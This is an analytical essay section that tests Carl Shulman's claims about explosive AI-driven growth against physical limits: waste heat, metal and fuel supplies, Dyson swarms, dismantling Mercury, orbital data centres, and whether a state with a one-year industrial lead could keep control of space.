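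The result depends heavily on location. Panels would change the reflectivity of the surface but not of the clouds, which account for much of Earth's total. Pale desert sand reflects about 35% of sunlight and a panel perhaps 5%, so panels in a desert would add about 60 watts of heat for every 80 watts of electricity. Covering the entire Sahara would supply about 36 times the world's present energy use and, with feedbacks, warm the planet by roughly 0.8°C. The open sea reflects only about 6%, so floating panels would add almost no heat. Shulman's platforms would therefore largely avoid both the heat limit and the shortage of land, although covering so much water would alter evaporation and winds, which this simple calculation omits.

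The heat limit applies fully to fission, fusion and any solar power that satellites send down to Earth, because they add heat that the surface would not otherwise receive. It applies in part to panels on bright ground, and hardly at all to panels at sea, wind power or hydroelectric power, which are limited instead by space or by the strength of the natural flow. Shulman's million watts per person is compatible with a livable climate only if nearly all of it comes from sunlight falling on naturally dark surfaces.

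Most research on waste heat is about how soon growth would reach the limit. In 1969, the Soviet scientist Mikhail Budyko wrote that at the growth rate of the time, the heat people produce would rival the heat Earth receives from the Sun in less than 200 years. Balbi and Lingam find that energy use growing by about 1% a year would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate when waste heat would heat Earth's surface to the boiling point of water, a threshold they call the Kelvin limit.

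Boiling is far too lenient a limit, since most life would be in trouble long before then. But with exponential growth, the choice of limit makes little difference to the date. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, boiling would take about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of new heat, which is four or five doublings beyond 10¹⁶. The growth rate matters much more. At 1% a year, energy use would take about 620 years to reach 10¹⁶ watts, but an economy that doubled every year would get there in nine.

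*Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026) rejects even steady 1% growth on statistical grounds. If that is right, an economy like today's would not reach the heat limit for a long time. But Shulman claims that AGI would break with past growth, so the historical record is weak evidence against him.

### Metals and fuels

Shulman discussed materials only briefly. He said more energy and better mining technology would let industry use lower-grade ores, as they have in the past whenever people feared that oil or some mineral was about to run out. Binder supports this by noting that mining is only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost would do little to slow growth.

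That argument works for the early doublings. If mining became ten times more expensive, it would cost about a tenth of what the economy now produces, which is bearable, but at a hundred times it would cost as much as everything else put together. Copper miners already dig up about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal, and halving the grade of the ore doubles that amount. In very poor rock, the copper atoms are locked inside the crystals of ordinary minerals, where crushing cannot free them, so the energy needed rises steeply.

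*The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power* compares the materials in Binder's lightweight solar power system with known supplies. Reserves are deposits that companies could mine profitably today, and resources also include poorer or less certain ones. All amounts are in millions of tonnes.

| Metal | For 10¹⁵ watts | For 6 × 10¹⁵ watts (all land covered) | Reserves | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
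| Iron | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 | At least 260,000 |
| Copper | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1,500 |
| Nickel | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | At least 350 |
| Tin | 12.4 | 73.9 | 6.0 | No figure |
| Caesium | 3.1 | 18.3 | 0.19 at most | No figure |

Replacing today's entire energy supply with this system would take 16 million tonnes of copper, less than a year's mining. Caesium and iodine would run short at around 10¹⁴ watts, but sea water contains plenty of iodine, and Binder thinks that panels without caesium should be possible. By his figures, the listed copper resources would run out at about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ watts, with panels covering less than a third of the land, although he writes that copper would become a constraint only once they covered most of it. Aluminium could replace much of the copper, and the design already uses it for long-distance power lines.

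Recycling would have to be extremely good, because these panels and batteries last only a year. At 6 × 10¹⁵ watts, losing a tenth of the copper at each replacement would use up more than half of today's reserves every year.

Shulman's argument about low-grade ores is weaker for gold and silver. Common rock contains about 0.004 grams of gold per tonne, so matching today's output of more than 3,000 tonnes a year would mean processing some 800 billion tonnes of rock. At $130 a tonne, this would cost about as much as the world economy produces in a year. Few buyers would pay that. Most gold goes into jewellery and bars, and the roughly 200,000 tonnes already mined could supply electronics makers for more than 700 years at their present rate of use. At 500 times that rate, it would last about a year and a half, so electronics makers would have to use much less gold per device or none. Binder's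 solar power system contains no gold or silver, so a shortage would not stop the energy supply from growing.

Fuels are scarcer than metals. Binder considers oil the one resource that would run short, because the cheap reserves would be gone once the economy had grown severalfold. Coal and gas would last longer, but their effect on the climate would limit their use before supply did.

The world's remaining coal, oil, gas and uranium could not sustain an industry of the size Shulman describes. Nachtrieb and Smith's estimates of these reserves add up to only two years' supply at 10¹⁶ watts. The uranium alone would last less than a week in reactors like today's, or perhaps a year in reactors that breed new fuel as they run. Deuterium, a form of hydrogen that fusion reactors could extract from sea water, would last about 50 million years. Heat is therefore the main limit on fusion, while fission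 would run out of fuel first unless breeder reactors could also use the uranium in sea water.

### Who would get to release the heat

New heat warms the whole planet, whichever country releases it. Shulman compared the problem to climate change and suggested that states might receive quotas or credits for emitting heat. They could divide these by population, roughly equally between countries, by past economic contribution, or by some mixture of the three.

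He raised the idea while discussing inequality. Singapore has about 8,000 people per square kilometre, while Canada and Australia have a few, so dividing Earth's energy by land area would leave Singaporeans with very little. Each Singaporean has 125 square metres of land, enough for about 10,000 watts from highly efficient panels. An equal share per person of the heat that would warm the planet by 1°C is about eight times as much. Quotas based on past economic contribution would favour countries that are already rich.

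Governments could also auction rights to natural resources. Shulman argued that once resources limited the economy, charging the market price for them would do little to discourage production, unlike high taxes on wages or investment today. The revenue could support people who no longer earned much from work.

Heat quotas would limit fusion plants, power from satellites and panels on pale deserts, but they would barely affect solar platforms at sea. Much of Shulman's million watts per person would have to come from the sea, so countries would also need to agree on who could cover which parts of it with platforms.

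## From Earth's limit to the whole output of the Sun

Nearly all sunlight misses Earth. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that the rest of the solar system offers about 2 billion times as much solar energy and capacity to shed heat. The figure comes from geometry. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts in all directions, and Earth blocks only a small disc of that light. If *R* is Earth's radius and *d* its distance from the Sun, Earth's share is

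$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi d^2} \approx 4.5\times10^{-10}$$

or one part in 2.2 billion. Shulman's rounder figure for the sunlight reaching Earth gives 1.9 billion. The same multiple applies to heat, because whatever absorbs the light must eventually radiate the same amount of energy away.

Shulman compared the Sun's total output with the sunlight that reaches Earth. An industry that already used his full budget of 10¹⁶ watts on Earth could grow by more than that ratio, because the Sun's output is 38 billion times that budget. He multiplied by a billion at most, which gave 50 trillion human brain equivalents for each person alive. At 20 watts each, they would need about 2% of the Sun's output.

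Capturing all of the Sun's output would take a Dyson sphere, a set of collectors surrounding the Sun. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed the idea in 1960. A rigid shell would be unstable, so the usual design is a swarm of collectors, each in its own orbit.

### Forty-four doublings

Shulman gives no date for using the Sun's whole output. The closest he comes is a remark to 80,000 Hours that if the economy doubled as fast as cyanobacteria, duckweed or fruit flies for a year, it would use up the natural resources of Earth and the solar system. A year would be enough, because the Sun's output is 44 doublings from today's 2 × 10¹³ watts, which would take 22 days at 12 hours per doubling and a little over four months at three days per doubling. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that people use less than a thousandth of the heat that Earth can handle, and that an industry that reproduced like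 insects could use the rest in a year.

His slower doubling times, and today's growth, give this timetable:

| Growth in energy use | Today to 10¹⁶ watts (9 doublings) | 10¹⁶ watts to the Sun's output (35 doublings) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every month | 9 months | 2 years 11 months | 3 years 8 months |
| Doubling every six months | 4.5 years | 17.5 years | 22 years |
| Doubling every year | 9 years | 35 years | 44 years |
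| 3% a year | 210 years | 820 years | About 1,000 years |

These are calculations from his premises, not his forecasts. The timeline begins only when the whole energy system is doubling at the stated rate, which could be years after AGI arrives.

In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Shulman told the podcast's host, Patel, that doublings that take four months, then two, then one, then two weeks soon run out, and that change then becomes "relatively glacial". If each doubling took half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into eight months, so physical limits would have to end the acceleration.

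Nachtrieb and Smith reach much longer timescales with a simpler model. Smith works at Blue Origin, a rocket company that would profit if industry moved into space. They suggest that AI could raise growth in electricity use from 3% to 15% a year, and calculate the time to reach the Sun's output as

$$t = \frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{L}{D_0}$$

where *r* is the growth rate, *L* the Sun's output and *D*₀ today's energy use. At 3% the formula gives about 1,020 years, and at 15% about 204. Energy use would equal all the sunlight reaching Earth after 60 years at the faster rate.

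The 60-year estimate is too short even if the 15% growth rate is right. That rate describes data centres, which used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, but the formula applies it to all energy use from the start. If energy use grew 15% a year from what data centres use now, it would take about 100 years to match the sunlight reaching Earth and about 240 to match the Sun's total output. Nachtrieb and Smith also assume the growth rate instead of deriving it, so their model is not evidence that AI will cause such growth. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev made a similar calculation in 1964 and found that energy use growing 1% a year would reach the Sun's output in 3,200 years.

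Once an economy used the Sun's whole output, the speed of light would slow its growth. Nachtrieb and Smith picture a civilisation spreading through a sphere of stars. Its energy supply rises with the cube of the sphere's radius, so the radius has to grow a third as fast, in percentage terms, as energy use. If energy use doubled every year, the edge of the sphere would have to move faster than light once the radius passed 4.3 light years, roughly the distance to the nearest star. Yearly doublings would therefore have to end at about the point where the economy was using all of the Sun's output.

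### Taking a planet apart

A sphere at Earth's distance from the Sun has an area of 2.8 × 10²³ square metres. If the collectors weighed one kilogram per square metre, they would need 85% of the mass of Mercury. A smaller sphere needs less material but gets hotter. In a complete sphere, the inner face of each collector looks at other hot collectors, so heat can escape only outward. The temperature *T* then satisfies

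$$\sigma T^4 = \frac{L}{4\pi d^2}$$

where σ is the physical constant from the formula for Earth's heat balance and *d* is now the sphere's radius.

| Radius of the sphere | Material at 1 kg per square metre | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury's distance from the Sun | 13% of Mercury | 360°C |
| Earth's distance | 85% of Mercury | 120°C |
| 1.7 times Earth's distance | 2.5 times Mercury | 27°C |

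Today's solar cells and chips would fail at 360°C and work badly, if at all, at 120°C. The second half of Shulman's claim, about capacity to shed heat, is therefore more demanding than the first. Running ordinary computers on all the Sun's energy would take a sphere wider than the orbit of Mars. Unless the collectors were much lighter, it would also take more material than Mercury contains.

The best-known construction schedule comes from *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), by the Oxford researchers Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg. It starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Machines use a tenth of the power to launch material into space, and turning that material into working collectors takes five years. The new collectors send back power for more mining. On these assumptions, Mercury is completely dismantled in 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four.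 The collector area doubles about 55 times, or once every seven months on average.

Energy is not the obstacle to dismantling Mercury. Launching a kilogram fast enough to escape the planet's gravity takes about nine million joules, and a solar collector at Mercury's distance from the Sun could gather enough energy within days to launch its own replacement. Dismantling the entire planet would take 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Sun gives off in about 80 minutes.

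Heat is a more serious problem. If the launchers lost only a tenth as much energy in heat as they put into the cargo, removing Mercury in four years would require the surface to reach roughly 4,000°C to radiate the heat away, hotter than the boiling point of iron. Keeping the ground near 700°C would mean the job would take more than 1,000 years. Much more efficient launchers or enormous radiators above the surface could shorten that, but without them 31 years looks optimistic.

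The asteroid belt, however, could supply enough material for about 28 of the 35 doublings beyond Earth before anyone had to start dismantling Mercury. Its mass is about 2.4 × 10²¹ kilograms. If all of that became collectors at Earth's distance from the Sun, they would catch a little under 1% of the Sun's light. Material is also easy to launch from asteroids, and because they are small and numerous, they can shed heat from far more surface than a planet of the same total mass.

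Distance makes monthly doublings much harder than yearly ones. A direct trip from Earth to Mercury takes about three and a half months, and NASA's MESSENGER probe, which swung past planets to save fuel, took six and a half years to enter orbit there. Machines built at Mercury avoid that trip, but collectors still have to spread out around the Sun, and half an orbit takes 44 days at Mercury's distance and six months at Earth's. By the formula for delays given earlier, a three-month wait before new equipment works lengthens a one-month doubling to 2.4 months, so the 35 doublings would take seven years instead of three. In the last doubling, the industry would have to build and place as many collectors as it had ever made before.

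Earth would need protection from the swarm. The builders could leave a gap for Earth's sunlight, giving up one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. But a complete swarm inside Earth's orbit would radiate all the energy it captured as infrared, and Earth would receive about as much of this infrared as it now receives sunlight. By the simple formula for waste heat, this would warm the planet by about 70°C. Even a swarm that caught 0.4% of the Sun's light would add roughly 1°C, unless it dimmed Earth's sunlight slightly or sent its heat in another direction. Moving industry off Earth therefore eases the planet's heat limit only until the swarm becomes very large.

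### Why computing would move first

Shulman expects industries that produce information to leave Earth before others. A factory in orbit would have to bring its goods down through the atmosphere, whereas a computer there could transmit a drug design.

Companies have begun to plan for this, though not because of waste heat, which is nowhere near a global limit today. Google announced Project Suncatcher in November 2025, with two prototype satellites due by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. Even at 100,000 watts each, a million satellites would use power equal to only half a percent of what the world uses now.

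Cooling is harder in a vacuum than on Earth because no air or water carries the heat away, but it is still manageable. An ideal radiator at 60°C sheds about 1,400 watts per square metre, counting both sides, so a billion-watt data centre would need about 0.7 square kilometres of radiators, compared with 2.5 square kilometres of solar panels. Real radiators would have to be somewhat larger because sunlight and heat from Earth would warm them too.

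Launch costs are currently the bigger barrier. Suppose a satellite weighs 20 kilograms for each kilowatt it supplies and lasts five years. At $1,500 a kilogram, roughly the list price of SpaceX's Falcon Heavy rocket, launching it costs $6,000 per kilowatt for each year of use. A kilowatt of electricity on Earth costs about $600 a year at seven cents a kilowatt-hour. At $200 a kilogram, the launch would cost $800 per kilowatt a year, close enough to compete. In its own study, Google arrived at the same $200 threshold and thought launch prices could fall that far by the mid-2030s.

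The gap matters less when chips are expensive. A chip that draws a kilowatt and costs $30,000, the price Shulman used, would cost about another $30,000 to launch with its share of the satellite. Putting it in orbit would therefore roughly double the cost of computing, not counting the cost of building the satellite or the difficulty of repairs. Some buyers might pay that if power or building permits on Earth became scarce enough. Shulman's order of events is plausible, but current projects are too small to test it.

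### Whether a one-year lead could last forever

Shulman argues that a state with the one-year lead described earlier, enough for 12 monthly doublings and 4,096-fold growth, could extend its advantage into space. By the time its rivals caught up technologically, its robots could already be on the Moon and all the asteroids. The gap in industrial and military power would remain, because power would then depend on natural resources and the leading state would hold nearly all of them. Its rivals would be too weak to take them.

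How much the first mover gains depends heavily on the doubling time. If both sides started from the same size and doubled at the same rate until the resources ran out, a one-year lead would give the first mover more than 99.9% of the resources with monthly doublings, 80% with six-month doublings, and two-thirds with yearly doublings, which fit the later estimates better. A two-to-one advantage could still last, but it would not leave the other side helpless.

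A year is also short for space travel. On the most fuel-efficient route, a spacecraft needs about 15 months to reach the middle of the asteroid belt. If 1,000 tonnes of machinery grew by a factor of 4,096, it would become about four million tonnes. That is less than four tonnes for each of the million or more asteroids wider than a kilometre, which might be enough to claim them but hardly enough to defend them.

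Rivals would also have reason to act before the gap widened, for instance by threatening the leader's launch sites. Shulman answers that explosive growth could undermine nuclear deterrence. The leader could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile, and tiny drones could find and sabotage stored nuclear weapons. But the leader would have to build these interceptors and drones first, so its rivals' threats would be most effective in the early months.

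A claim could last "indefinitely" only if its defenders could hold it against attack. When Patel asked about war between stars, Shulman said he did not know whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage. An attacker can send little mass across such distances, and a grain of dust could destroy anything travelling at close to the speed of light. Yet an attack that used 1,000 years of a star's output could be worthwhile if the winner then held the new star for a billion years. Within the solar system, distance protects a defender much less, and the claim would depend mainly on the leader's larger industry.

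The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 calls the exploration and use of space "the province of all mankind". Shulman said it describes space as "the common heritage of all mankind", but that phrase, without "all", comes from the Moon Agreement of 1979, which the United States, Russia and China have never joined. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty matters more here, because it forbids states to appropriate any part of space by claiming sovereignty, using it or occupying it.

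The treaty formally prohibits the land grab that Shulman fears, but states could still expand a great deal without breaking it. They keep ownership of whatever they launch, so the builder of a swarm of collectors would own the swarm but not its orbits. A 2015 American law lets companies own the material they extract from asteroids, and the United States maintains that extraction is not appropriation. Any state can also leave the treaty on one year's notice. At one doubling a month, that is enough time for the 12 doublings in Shulman's example. So although his wording was wrong, Shulman was right not to count on the treaty to stop an expansion.

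Shulman wants countries to settle the matter before anyone has a lead. He thinks the Netherlands, whose lithography machines the leading AI companies depend on, should ask now for treaty assurances that the United States will not seize the oceans or space. He would back these up with inspections, and the Dutch would need enough AI expertise of their own to check how American systems had been trained. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also lists races to grab resources in space among the major challenges of the period, and recommends starting early on a legal framework for property claims.

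A leader could be generous while giving up little of its energy. If it shared a thousandth of the Sun's output equally among eight billion people, each would receive about 5 × 10¹³ watts, more than twice what all of humanity uses today. Making a promise to share binding is harder, since a leader with thousands of times more industry than anyone else could break it without much fear of punishment.
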